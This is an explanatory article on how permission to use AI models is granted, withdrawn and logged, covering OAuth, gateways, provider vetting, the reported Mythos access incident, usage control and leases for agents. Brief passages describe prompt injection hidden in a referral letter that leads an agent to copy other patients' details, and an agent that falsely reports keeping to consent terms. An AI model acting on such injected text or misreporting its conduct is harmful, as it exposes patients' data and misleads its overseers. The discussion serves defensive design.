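# Consent, Revocation and Logging of Access to AI Models

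## What does it mean to consent to, revoke and log access to an AI model?

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Once an organisation deploys a model, other people can send it questions, documents or images and get back text, code or actions. Access is the ability to do this. It normally requires somebody's permission, which that person may later want to withdraw. Computer scientists were working on this problem, under the name of access control, well before language models needed protecting, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI models.

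Two features of AI models complicate older ideas about access. A request to a model often contains information about people outside the conversation. Many models also now work as agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI capabilities and risks, describes agents as systems that pursue goals using tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, with much less human oversight than before. Permission to use a model can therefore include permission to read files or act on other services.

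### The routes to a model

The most familiar way to use an AI model is through a chat application such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, where a person signs in and types. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people need in practice before they can use an AI system, points out that a good interface removes the need for technical skill, for malicious users as much as for anyone else. A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send the requests, using a secret key instead of a sign-in page. In both cases the provider runs the computers, so it could check permission for every request.

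A customer can also buy access from a cloud reseller such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. The customer then deals with AWS's accounts and records. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock can store the full request and response for each call, along with the time, the account, the model and the identity that made the call. AWS leaves this logging off by default, and even when a customer turns it on, it misses calls that arrive through some of Bedrock's other entry points.

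An organisation may prefer to route its staff's requests to the provider through its own server, called a gateway. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this arrangement for its programming agent, Claude Code. Developers sign in to the gateway, which forwards their requests with a credential that the organisation holds. The organisation can then handle sign-in, budgets and audit logging in one place. The provider may see all staff traffic under one credential, in which case only the organisation can tell one person from another.

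A provider's own staff and contractors can also have access to a model, and choosing customers carefully does not control that access. Outsiders know little about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the systems that AI companies use internally among the main gaps in public knowledge. One case became public in April 2026. Anthropic had offered Mythos, a model that it billed as unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to a small group of companies, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* then reported that Anthropic was looking into unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic said that it had so far found no breach beyond that environment.

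Finally, some developers publish the weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers. Some much smaller models run on a personal computer. Someone running their own copy sends no requests to the developer, who cannot monitor its use or take it back. Developers give this as one reason for keeping weights closed.

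### Whose permission counts

Consent to the use of a model usually involves at least three parties, each with a say over different things. The provider decides who may use the model and on what terms. The deployer, or whoever holds the account, decides who may use that account and which of its documents may go into the model. The people whose data those documents contain may also have a claim, though they often have no account and may not know that a model is involved.

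A data breach in Australia shows that a person can have one of these permissions without another. The NSW Reconstruction Authority, a New South Wales state agency, held personal details of applicants to its Resilient Homes Program. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary staff member uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* gives the number of people affected as 2,031 and lists names, addresses, dates of birth and health information among the contents.

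The worker chose to use ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers to the public, so both user and provider had agreed to its use. The agency, however, had not authorised the tool. The applicants had given their details to a housing programme, but that did not mean they had agreed to have a chatbot process them. The agency says that its internal security systems remained secure and that it found no evidence of the data appearing publicly or reaching a third party. It addressed the missing permissions by blocking uploads of personal information to AI tools, limiting manual downloads from core systems and telling staff which AI platforms they may not use.

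### The vocabulary of access

The standard picture of access control dates from 1975. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that engineers still draw on, describes a conceptual wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard has to know who may come in, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove who they are.

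*Authentication* is proving identity, for example with a password or a secret key that a program sends with each request. *Authorisation* is deciding whether that identity may have a particular kind of access. People often confuse the two, which matters for revocation. A former contractor whose password still works can authenticate, but the system still has to determine whether the contractor should still have access.

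A *grant* is the recorded permission that the guard consults. A complete grant specifies who may use which resources, for which operations, on whose authority and until when. Its *scope* is the operations and resources it covers. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an airline's reservation agents may make and cancel bookings but not print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

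Disputes about consent are often about its scope. According to National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room*, a lawsuit against Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, alleges that patients were told an AI tool would be in use during appointments, but not that their conversations would go to the tool's vendor or that the vendor might keep them for commercial purposes. If the allegations are true, the patients consented to only part of what took place.

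A *token* is a piece of data that a program presents to show that it holds a grant. It descends from the "capability" in the 1975 glossary, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves the presenter's right to enter. The alternative is an access control list, where the system checks the requester's identity against a list of authorized names. An owner who wants to revoke access can remove a name from the list, but does not have the ticket, because the holder keeps it.

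*Revocation* is the withdrawal of a grant before it expires. It is rarely instantaneous, and the *exposure window* is the time between when access should have ended and when it stops working.

An *access log* records which account made each request, when, to which model and, in some systems, the content. Each entry identifies an account, which is not necessarily a person. The 1975 glossary uses the term "protection group" for an identity that several individuals share, and a team that shares one API key has created such a group. Anthropic tells organisations to issue one key per developer so that they can attribute usage to each developer and remove one person's access without removing everyone's.

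### Where the decision happens and where it takes effect

Modern systems tend to split the guard's job between two components. A *policy decision point* compares a request with the rules and returns an answer. A *policy enforcement point*, which sits in the path of the request, obtains that answer and then lets the request through or blocks it. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a standard set of messages between the two, so an organisation can combine products from different vendors without either depending on the other's inner workings.

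Whether to grant access can depend on more than a person's name. In guidance for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues describe a method that weighs attributes of the person, the resource, the requested operation and sometimes the surroundings. These attributes could include the time of day or whether a contract is still in force.

When one component decides on access and another enforces it, a refusal takes effect only if an enforcement point is on the route the request takes. If staff can reach a provider directly with their own keys, the company gateway's rules do not apply to those requests.

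Saltzer and Schroeder had already stated the general requirement, which they called *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They considered it the primary underpinning of a protection system. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

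Checking authority takes time, so a designer may have the system remember the answer and reuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism towards such proposals, and added that when someone's authority changes, the system must update the remembered answers too. The warning fits current practice fairly well, since a token that works for an hour without any further check is a remembered answer that the system reuses for an hour. Such a token is not necessarily wrong, because Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and treated a violation as a reason to examine that part of the design closely. After doing so, a designer may decide that an hour is acceptable for a model that rewrites press releases but far too long for one that can read medical files.

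### A clinic, a contractor and day 40

In a hypothetical case, a clinic hires a contractor to sort and summarise referral letters, and gives the contractor 90 days' access to a hosted model through the clinic's gateway. The contractor uses an agent for the work, and the clinic allows the agent to read the shared document store that holds the letters. The contract ends early, on day 40.

On paper there is one permission, and it is now over. In the software there are several doors, and each accepts something different:

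| Door | What opens it | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's gateway | A key that the clinic issued to the contractor | The clinic |
| The shared document store | A token that the contractor's agent holds | Whoever administers the store |
| The provider's API | The clinic's own key, which stays on the gateway | The clinic or the provider, but closing it cuts off the whole clinic |

If nobody acts, the contractor's access runs until day 90, an exposure window of 50 days. If the clinic cancels the gateway key but forgets the document store, the contractor loses access to the clinic's model, but the agent's token still opens the letters. The contractor could then connect the agent to another model and keep reading. The patients named in the letters have an interest in which of these happens, but they can't revoke any of the access themselves.

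Someone may also revoke access while the agent is in the middle of a task. Saltzer and Schroeder raised this problem about files. When an owner withdraws access from a person who is using a file, letting that person finish may be unacceptable if the contents are sensitive, but cutting them off immediately may badly disrupt the work. The same dilemma arises when an agent is halfway through a batch of letters, except that the contractor may not even be at the keyboard.

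### Explicit, revocable, logged

Any access the clinic gives should be *explicit*, *revocable* and *logged*. Access is explicit if someone can point to a grant that shows who may do what, on whose authority and until when. It is revocable if the person with that authority can end it early and it then actually stops. It is logged if each use leaves an entry. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, though a vendor may well sell them together.

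Suppose the clinic gives the agent a 90-day token that the document store accepts without checking whether the clinic still allows access. The grant is explicit, but the clinic can't cancel it early. If everyone at the clinic, including the contractor, instead uses the same provider key, the clinic can revoke access in a minute by changing the key. But it has no record of who had permission for what, and it can't shut out the contractor without shutting out the nurses. A clinic that buys its model through Bedrock could write careful grants and cancel them promptly, but still have no record of any requests because nobody turned on logging.

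Logging can also be used on its own. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get the papers, but the next user will see from the damage that someone broke in. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a clever attacker can remove the traces.

A record of consent does not prove that anyone consented. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports on a proposed class action in San Diego over Abridge, an AI tool that records medical appointments and drafts the notes. The plaintiff says he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from his July appointment. According to the complaint, the tool automatically inserted statements into medical charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented",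 even where the patient said this never happened. A court has yet to test the claim, and Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation. Software could easily produce the alleged fault by adding the same sentence to every chart, whatever anyone said in the room.

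## How can permission to use a model be made explicit and checkable?

A bare statement that someone consented, like the one alleged at Sharp HealthCare, gives a later reviewer nothing to check. A useful grant of permission includes details the reviewer can compare with other evidence, such as the notice on the screen that day or the requests that reached the model.

### What a grant has to record

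For the clinic's contractor, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | The contractor, through a gateway account that nobody else uses |
| Acting through | The contractor's referral-summary agent |
| Model | One named model, in the version that the clinic tested |
| Scope | Send letters and receive summaries; read the referrals folder; no editing, deleting or sharing |
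| Purpose | Sorting and summarising referral letters for the clinic |
| Granted by | The practice manager |
| Notice shown | Contractor AI notice, version 3, with the file's hash |
| Valid | Day 1 to day 90, unless the practice manager withdraws it earlier |

The gateway can enforce some of these entries automatically by checking the account, model and date of each request and refusing any that don't match. Purpose is much harder to check, because a request to summarise a letter looks the same whether the contractor is working for the clinic or for somebody else. The purpose entry is mostly useful to a person who reviews the contractor's use afterwards.

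The grant should include the model's version because models change quickly, sometimes while keeping the same name. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a gateway run by the ICT school at Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, where technical staff added Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release. If the clinic had done the same, a grant for "Claude" with no version would have covered the new model before anyone had looked at it.

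The *hash* in the notice entry is a short string that a program computes from the file. Changing one word of the notice produces a different string. If the clinic keeps a copy of each version, it can later show which text the contractor saw.

Filling in "granted by" may also show that a permission is missing. The practice manager may run the gateway but not control the document store, in which case the clinic needs a second approval from whoever controls the store. The patients don't appear in the record, and the contractor's grant doesn't count as their permission.

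### API keys and the OAuth flow

An API key alone carries almost none of this information. It is a long random string that the provider's server uses to look up an account. Anyone who has the string can do whatever the account allows until the key expires or someone cancels it. The clinic could record the rest of the grant in a spreadsheet, but the server would not check requests against it.

An organisation can attach limits to its API keys. Fontys issued separate keys for groups and projects, each with its own permissions, routing rules and spending limit. Many organisations seem to be less careful. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, cites industry figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity in its own right.

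OAuth is the common standard by which a person lets one program act for them at another service without giving it their password. Suppose that the contractor's agent needs letters from the document store. In the usual version of the flow, the agent's developer has already registered the program with the store's authorisation server, which issues tokens. The rest goes as follows:

1. The agent opens the authorisation server's page in the contractor's browser. The request contains the agent's registered identifier, the scope it wants ("read the referrals folder"), an address to return to and the hash of a secret that the agent has just generated.
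2. The contractor signs in. The password goes to the authorisation server and never to the agent.
3. The page shows which program is asking and for what scope, and the contractor allows or refuses it.
4. If the contractor allows it, the server sends the browser back to the agent's address with a code that works once and expires quickly.
5. The agent sends the code and the original secret directly to the server. The server checks that the secret matches the earlier hash, then issues an access token, often a short-lived one.
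6. The agent attaches the token to each request. The document store checks who issued it, whether it has expired and whether its scope covers the letter.

Steps 4 and 5 use an intermediate code because web addresses leak easily, for example into browser histories. A thief who finds the code can't exchange it without the secret.

Instead of a bare key, the clinic now has a credential whose program, scope and expiry the store can check. The standard flow has no required field for the purpose or the version of a notice. It also shows the approval page to whoever signs in, in this case the contractor, who may open the letters but has no authority to decide which programs may read them. The clinic has to exercise that authority elsewhere, for instance by limiting which programs its users can approve.

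Scopes can also be too coarse to specify how an agent may use the output it receives. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a proposal for recording consent between agents, gives the example of an agent with permission to run another agent's data analysis. The scope doesn't specify whether the agent may keep the output after the session, combine it with other people's results or pass it to a third agent. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program describe in more detail what it wants to do, but Kadaboina objects that it has no versioning and no way to renew consent when the terms change.

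### Naming both the user and the agent

If an agent borrows the contractor's credentials, the document store receives only the contractor's identity. A delegated token identifies both the contractor and the agent. In one common format, the JSON Web Token, the "sub" (subject) field identifies the person the agent acts for, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The authorisation server signs the token, so the store can detect any later change to either identity. The store can then apply a rule that depends on both, for example one that lets the contractor delete letters directly but lets the agent only read them.

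Permission is harder to check when the agent passes work on. Suppose it sends a handwritten letter to a transcription agent, which calls a translation agent. Otsuka and colleagues propose a principle for such chains called *scope attenuation*, under which each handover can narrow the permissions but never widen them. They judge that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that there is still no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. The document store would receive a request from an unfamiliar translation agent, with no agreed way to trace that agent's authority back to the contractor.

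The contractor may also be away from the computer when the agent needs permission. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets them approve requests from their own device. The agent asks the authorisation server for permission and identifies the person who can give it. The server sends a request to that person's phone and issues a token only if they approve, so the agent can't approve its own request. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep up with autonomous agents. An agent that needs forty separate permissions in an hour would leave the contractor with forty requests to answer.

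All of this assumes that the service accepts agents. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether it should when a user wants an agent to do things in an account that the user could already do by hand. They define the delegated authority as revocable, limited in scope and "identity-preserving", meaning that the agent represents the account holder and does not become a new one.

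Zhang and Xu argue on economic grounds that users and developers will hesitate to invest in agents if a platform can shut them out at will. They also argue that an agent's developer will spend too little on preventing harm to other people if users can bring any agent they like. They favour a middle arrangement, in which a platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated once the agent meets verifiable requirements, including explicit authorisation, revocability and auditability. They support this with a mathematical model and illustrative simulations rather than a working scheme. The proposal still matters for the clinic, because even a carefully written grant is of little use if the document store's owner bans automated access.

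### A gateway that waits for consent

Huijts and Suilen piloted the Fontys gateway for six months with 300 users. Students and staff sign in with their university accounts and choose a model from a list. When someone first chooses a model that requires consent, a dialog covers the chat window. The dialog for Claude Sonnet 4.0 has separate checkboxes for where the provider processes the data, the lack of information about training data, the likelihood of false answers and the cost. The user has to tick every box, one at a time. Anyone who declines goes back to the list.

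A separate panel shows each consent with its date and lets the user withdraw it. Withdrawing consent immediately blocks the model until the user consents again.

Huijts and Suilen are less clear about which component blocks access. They write that the chat interface stores consent decisions locally and that the gateway refuses access without that record. Both can be true only if the gateway has some way to receive decisions from the chat interface. If only the chat interface blocks access, a student with an API key could send requests without ever seeing the consent dialog.

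For API access, Fontys instead required applicants to show that they had first experimented on their own computers, describe their project and estimate their usage. Students also needed a supervisor's endorsement. A small technical team reviewed each request by hand, usually approved suitable ones within one or two working days, and kept the correspondence in email. The team made an explicit decision about every key, but Huijts and Suilen acknowledge that this process led to inconsistent thresholds and left little audit trail. A later reviewer would therefore have had trouble finding out why a decision was made.

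The people who built and ran the system also wrote the report on it, and they had not yet tested whether the dialogs lead people to make better choices. A dialog also wouldn't have helped the housing applicants in New South Wales, because a user can't consent for someone else.

### Acceptance and adherence

Kadaboina built a consent system for the users of an unnamed consumer technology company. In every session, it checked whether the user had accepted the current terms, and it linked each acceptance to an exact version of the terms and to the user's previous acceptance. The company could therefore prove exactly what people had accepted. But the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen (an anecdotal figure, not one from a published dataset), so the company had no reason to think that users had read the terms.

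Kadaboina's answer for AI agents, *Anumati*, takes its name from a Sanskrit word for consent. It adds two kinds of record to the terms themselves:

- A *policy document* contains the terms of the agent that provides a service. It has a version number and a hash, and splits the terms into separate clauses with stable identifiers.
- A *consent record* contains the calling agent's response to that version. The agent has to state for every clause whether it understood it and whether it disputes it. It can accept some clauses and dispute others, in which case the service blocks only the functions that the disputed clauses govern.
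- An *adherence event* records a decision about one attempted action. It cites the relevant clause, gives the outcome (permit, deny or escalate) and explains the reasoning in ordinary language.

A consent record proves that an agent agreed to a document at a certain time. Kadaboina argues that it does not show whether the agent kept to the terms, and that only a record made at each action can.

To demonstrate the idea, Kadaboina connected two agents that both use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. One offers data analysis and forbids, among other things, combining session data to profile people's behaviour. The other, which writes marketing reports, accepted the terms and then tried two calls. Its own software refused the first, which gave "behavioural profiling" as its purpose, before it reached the analysis agent. The second gave "statistical analysis" as its purpose and went through.

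In the demonstration, the calling agent supplied the purpose itself, so if it had written "statistical analysis" on the first call and profiled people anyway, the record would have looked compliant. Kadaboina concedes that a malicious agent could claim to understand a prohibition and then break it, but replies that the record would at least establish bad faith, which a court might find easier to deal with than an agent that had said nothing. That seems right about liability, but "proof of adherence" is too strong a name for an agent's own account of its behaviour. Even in an honest system, the written reasoning may not be reliable, since language models sometimes give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer.

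In what Kadaboina calls the protocol's delegated mode, the service evaluates each adherence event itself, and the caller must wait for its permission. The service could still be wrong about the purpose, but it would no longer depend on the caller to refuse its own request.

*Anumati* is partly built. The Python code computes hashes and checks that the records link up correctly, and it comes with 35 unit tests. Kadaboina also used a program to explore every possible state of a small abstract version of the protocol, and found no violation of nine required properties, including that no call goes ahead without a consent record. The exploration covered only a few policy versions and actions, so it does not prove that the properties hold for systems of every size. The checking code does not yet verify digital signatures, and the calling agent's signature in the demonstration is empty. How to verify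 that an agent really processed a clause remains an open question. The approach looks most plausible inside one company or between partners that already trust each other, where Kadaboina also expects people to use it first.

### Deciding who qualifies

A provider may want to know more about a customer before granting access. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of twenty ways to govern AI models during use, includes per-customer licensing, in which the provider restricts access to identified customers under documented terms. The provider can set different permissions for an organisation, a project or a single key.

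The four providers that Ansari examined all do some version of this, but their ordinary tiers have little to do with trust. OpenAI's paid usage tiers require between $5 and $1,000 of spending, which shows that a customer can pay. Google goes further for some advanced models, including Claude Mythos, by requiring customers to go through an explicit consent process.

Ansari rates licensing as "currently deployable", which means only that major providers already sell the necessary technology. He also tests each mechanism against twelve combinations of adversary and capability. He finds licensing adequate in three, partly adequate in two, inadequate in one, and not applicable to the other six. He distinguishes an authenticated customer account from the full "know your customer" checks of financial regulation.

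A model that finds software flaws can help people exploit them as well as repair them, so it is unusually important to know who is using it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and then added higher tiers for people willing to do more to show that they are defenders.

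The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most companies start with Daybreak Blue, which covers approved defensive work inside the organisation. Daybreak Red covers advanced work and needs separate approval. Organisations in the Red tier are eligible for a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

OpenAI decides whether to approve applicants by weighing identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It asks applicants to describe their organisation and its capabilities, the defensive work they plan and the OpenAI workspace they expect to use. Individuals must be at least 18, pass identity verification and turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires a hardware key. Existing individual users had to comply by 1 October 2026 to keep their access.

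Companies go through a separate process in which OpenAI may verify the organisation instead of each employee. They must supply a list of approved users, and can work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. An administrator then enables access for particular users or projects.

These requirements fill in much of the clinic's table by specifying a named holder, a stated purpose, a limited scope and an identifiable authority. The entry about other people's permission is again the weak one. An identity check can establish that an applicant is a real security consultant, but not that the owner of the system the consultant wants to test has agreed. Unless OpenAI asks that owner, it is relying on the consultant's documents or word.

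### Who is at the keyboard?

Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, but for Mythos Preview it chose the participating organisations itself. The unauthorised access it began investigating in April 2026 shows that knowing which organisations were chosen may reveal little about who ends up using a model.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private Discord group got into Mythos on the day it was publicly announced. The details come mainly from Bloomberg, which cited a person familiar with the matter. The article describes one member of the group as a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group used that person's access and guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's earlier practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group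 reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published.

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and that Bloomberg's source claimed the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's statement to CBS News did not confirm these details, and the company appears not to have published its findings.

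The reports do not establish whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos. If the contractor did, the system may have worked as designed: it received a valid credential from an authorised account and could not detect that several other people were using it. If the contractor had permission only for other work, the system would have let a genuine user reach a model outside that user's scope because it relied on an obscure address instead of a proper check. The detail about guessing the model's location suggests the second explanation but does not prove it.

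A narrower grant and a check on every request would help with a scope failure, but they would do much less about a contractor who shares access willingly. David Lindner, a security executive who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because the roughly 40 companies with access had probably given it to thousands of people. The figure of thousands is his estimate, but Anthropic could vet all 40 companies closely and still know nothing about most of the individuals who would sign in.

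A hardware key like those OpenAI requires makes access harder to share, since nobody can paste it into a chat message. Its owner can still sign in and hand over the laptop, or run other people's requests for them. The key shows only that someone who had it completed the sign-in.

With an agent, the problem can arise even when the user is honest. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can change an agent's behaviour through text it reads, without altering the underlying model. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a referral letter, telling the agent to copy other patients' details into its summary. The document store would still receive a valid token with the contractor and the agent named in the right fields, and the request would fall within the scope the clinic had approved.

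## How does continuous consent differ from one-time consent?

The clinic's contractor had the right to use the model on day 1 and lost it on day 40. Whether access stops that day depends on when the software checks the conditions of the grant.

Let P be the conditions for access, for example "the contract is in force and the request comes from the contractor's account", and let t₀ be the moment when access begins. Under one-time consent, the system allows access if P holds at t₀, then lets it continue without rechecking P until the grant expires or someone withdraws it. Under continuous consent, the system allows access at a later time t only if P has held at every moment from t₀ to t. Access ends the first time P fails, and it doesn't resume automatically if P becomes true again.

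Software can't check a condition at every moment. It checks at intervals or when something happens, so access can continue after the condition fails, at least until the next check. When those checks happen also depends on what the system treats as one access. If the gateway treats the contractor's 90 days as a single access, it checks P once. If it treats each request as a new access, it checks P whenever a letter is submitted, which is almost the same as continuous consent when requests take a few seconds. But if a hosted agent receives one request and works on it for six hours, the gateway checks P only at the start, and the agent can keep working for hours after P stops being true.

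### Usage control

The standard model of permission that has to remain valid is UCON, short for usage control. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed it as a generalisation of access control. In the older picture, a right exists whether or not anyone is using it, and allows repeated access until someone revokes it. A UCON system decides whether the right exists when somebody tries to use it, and can keep deciding during use. The decision can rest on any of the following:

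- *Authorisations* depend on attributes of the user and of the thing they want to use, such as a contractor's role or a folder's security label.
- *Obligations* are things that somebody has to do, such as accepting a licence. That person need not be the user: a child who wants to join a website may need a parent's agreement.
- *Conditions* are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

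The system can check each of these before access starts or while it continues. For authorisations, Park and Sandhu write the two checks as follows:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the user, o is the object, r is a right such as "read", and ATT stands for attributes. The first line means that the system allows access only if the test before access (preA) is true. Passing this test doesn't guarantee access, so a designer can add other rules. The second line means that the system stops access whenever the test during use (onA) is false. A system could use only the second rule, letting everyone in and later removing anyone who fails the test, but Park and Sandhu expect most systems to use both.

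Using an object can change the attributes that determine access to it. Suppose only ten people may use an object at once. When an eleventh arrives, the system lets them in, finds that the count has passed ten, and ends the session that started earliest or, in another version, the one that has been idle longest. The person who loses access hasn't broken any rule, and nothing about them has changed. Prepaid credit works similarly, since each use reduces the balance used in the next check. A spending limit on an API key works the same way for access to a model.

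In 2004, Park and Sandhu wrote that systems rarely implemented ongoing authorisation. Casbin, an open-source authorisation library, now has a usage control (UCON) extension that enforces rules throughout a session. Developers add the conditions and obligations in program code instead of the policy file, so a reviewer who reads only the policy file will miss them.

In UCON, the patients in the clinic's letters are "identifiees", people whose private information an object contains and who hold certain rights over it. Park and Sandhu thought users, providers and identifiees should ideally all take part in the decision, but they left the relations among these three groups out of the core model.

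### Re-checking, asking again and free withdrawal

People may call consent "continuous" when a machine re-checks conditions, when a person is asked again, or when a person can withdraw at any time. A system can have any one of these features without the others.

Enforcing the ten-person limit requires only re-checking. The system monitors the number of sessions and ends one when necessary, without asking for anyone's consent or having to offer a way to withdraw it.

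In Park and Sandhu's licence example, the user has to click "agree" every time they want access. The system checks nothing after the click and provides no cancel button. A designer can turn this into one-time consent by adding a single attribute, "registered", which the system sets to "yes" after the first agreement and checks from then on. Park and Sandhu also mention a version that asks again after every five hours of use, where the user can refuse only when the system asks.

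Where an organisation relies on a person's consent to process their data, Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person withdraw it at any time, and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. The article does not require the organisation to ask again, or to have software that re-checks consent. A patient could withdraw consent by telephone, and the receptionist could write it down, while the contractor's agent goes on reading that patient's letters until somebody changes the settings. The patient has fully exercised the right, but the withdrawal does not affect the agent's access until some part of the system checks the patient's decision again. The Fontys gateway comes closer to linking withdrawal to that check, because withdrawing consent in its panel blocks the model immediately.

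### Leases

A lease is permission that lapses unless somebody renews it. Gray and Cheriton devised the technique in *Leases* (1989) to keep local copies of files up to date across a network. A workstation that opens a file receives a lease on it for, say, ten seconds. If it opens the file again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server again. While a lease is in force, the server may not change the file unless the leaseholder approves. If a leaseholder crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire.

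A lease is attractive for model access because permission ends unless it is renewed. The clinic could replace its 90-day grant with a one-day lease that the gateway renews each morning if the staff records still list the contractor. If the clinic removed the contractor from those records on day 40, access would end by the next morning, even if nobody cancelled the key.

The clinic should be more careful about copying the rest of the design, because Gray and Cheriton's lease also guarantees its holder that the owner will not change the leased data during the term without the holder's approval. A document store that accepts a one-hour token without further checks similarly guarantees the token's holder access for the full hour. If the clinic wants to stop access sooner, it needs a separate way to cancel the lease.

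Leases reduce checking because one check covers several requests. If a client makes R requests a second and its lease lasts t seconds, each check covers an average of 1 + Rt requests. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 file reads a second on a workstation that was recompiling a program, so a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to about 10% of what it would be if the client checked every time. Longer leases saved little more.

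With a ten-second lease, an agent that sends one request a minute would still make about 86% of the checks. An hour's lease would cut that to under 2%, but the contractor could then keep access for up to an hour after the clinic wanted it to end.

A person's judgment can also expire unless renewed, like a lease. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee et al., 2025) proposes a system in which privacy experts record their judgments about a case, such as its legal basis and whether the people concerned know the purpose. Software uses these judgments to determine whether a given use of data is lawful. The system periodically cancels individual judgments, so the expert has to make them again.

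### When the agent or its work changes

A lease that ends only at a set time continues even if the agent changes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give the example of a coding agent that a user has authorised to diagnose a failing test. During the session, the agent saves untrusted output as a rule for later use, or replaces a local test with a tool that connects to the network. The agent keeps its permission, although the user judged it only as it was before the change.

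Zhang and Zhang call the question of when a grant survives a change like this *authorisation continuity*. Under their definition, every protected action needs a currently valid lease. The user sets two limits when granting permission. The *effect ceiling* is the most the agent may ever do under the grant, and the *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change the grant can survive. Below the ceiling, the agent's active permission can shrink freely but can grow only if the evidence meets the grant's requirements. No evidence the agent produces during the session can raise the ceiling. A monitor outside the agent's control checks each protected action against both limits and suspends the grant after any change outside the envelope, even if the next action would be well below the ceiling.

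The clinic might write an envelope that lets the agent remember a hospital's abbreviations but not switch to another model. Zhang and Zhang also count a change in the task. If the agent moves from drafting summaries to sending them, its mistakes become harder to undo even though its software is the same.

Zhang and Zhang's lease expires when the agent has used up its budget of protected actions, rather than after a set time. If the contractor's agent sat idle for a month, the lease would still be valid unless the clinic had revoked it or added a deadline, which Zhang and Zhang allow. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) points out that a lease listing only resources and types of effect doesn't distinguish between two effects of the same type on the same resource. For example, permission to edit a patient's summary would cover both a correction that the clinic wanted and one that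 it didn't.

Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects cannot exceed the ceiling if the monitor handles every protected action and correctly bounds what each will do, and if the agent passes on no permissions beyond its own and can't alter the monitor. Their proposal is formal, and they report no experiments. They leave for future study, among other questions, how often harmless changes would suspend a useful agent.

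Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes tying an agent's authority to current evidence about it. Evidence counts only while it is valid and applicable. Suppose the clinic tested its agent on typed letters, and a hospital then starts sending handwritten ones. The test results are still genuine, but they no longer apply to the work. Under Shajari's scheme, the claim that the agent summarises letters accurately would lose its support, and the clinic's policy might allow the agent only to draft summaries for a nurse to check. New tests on handwriting could restore the old permission, up to a limit the clinic had set. These permissions could change without any change to the agent, the contract or the policy.

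A counter called the *authority epoch* goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order is approved in epoch 41 and then waits in a queue. While it waits, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The last gateway before the market compares the two epoch numbers and rejects the order. OWASP, a group that publishes security guidance, calls a similar failure "workflow authorization drift". In its example, a purchasing agent keeps using an old token after its user has lowered the spending limit.

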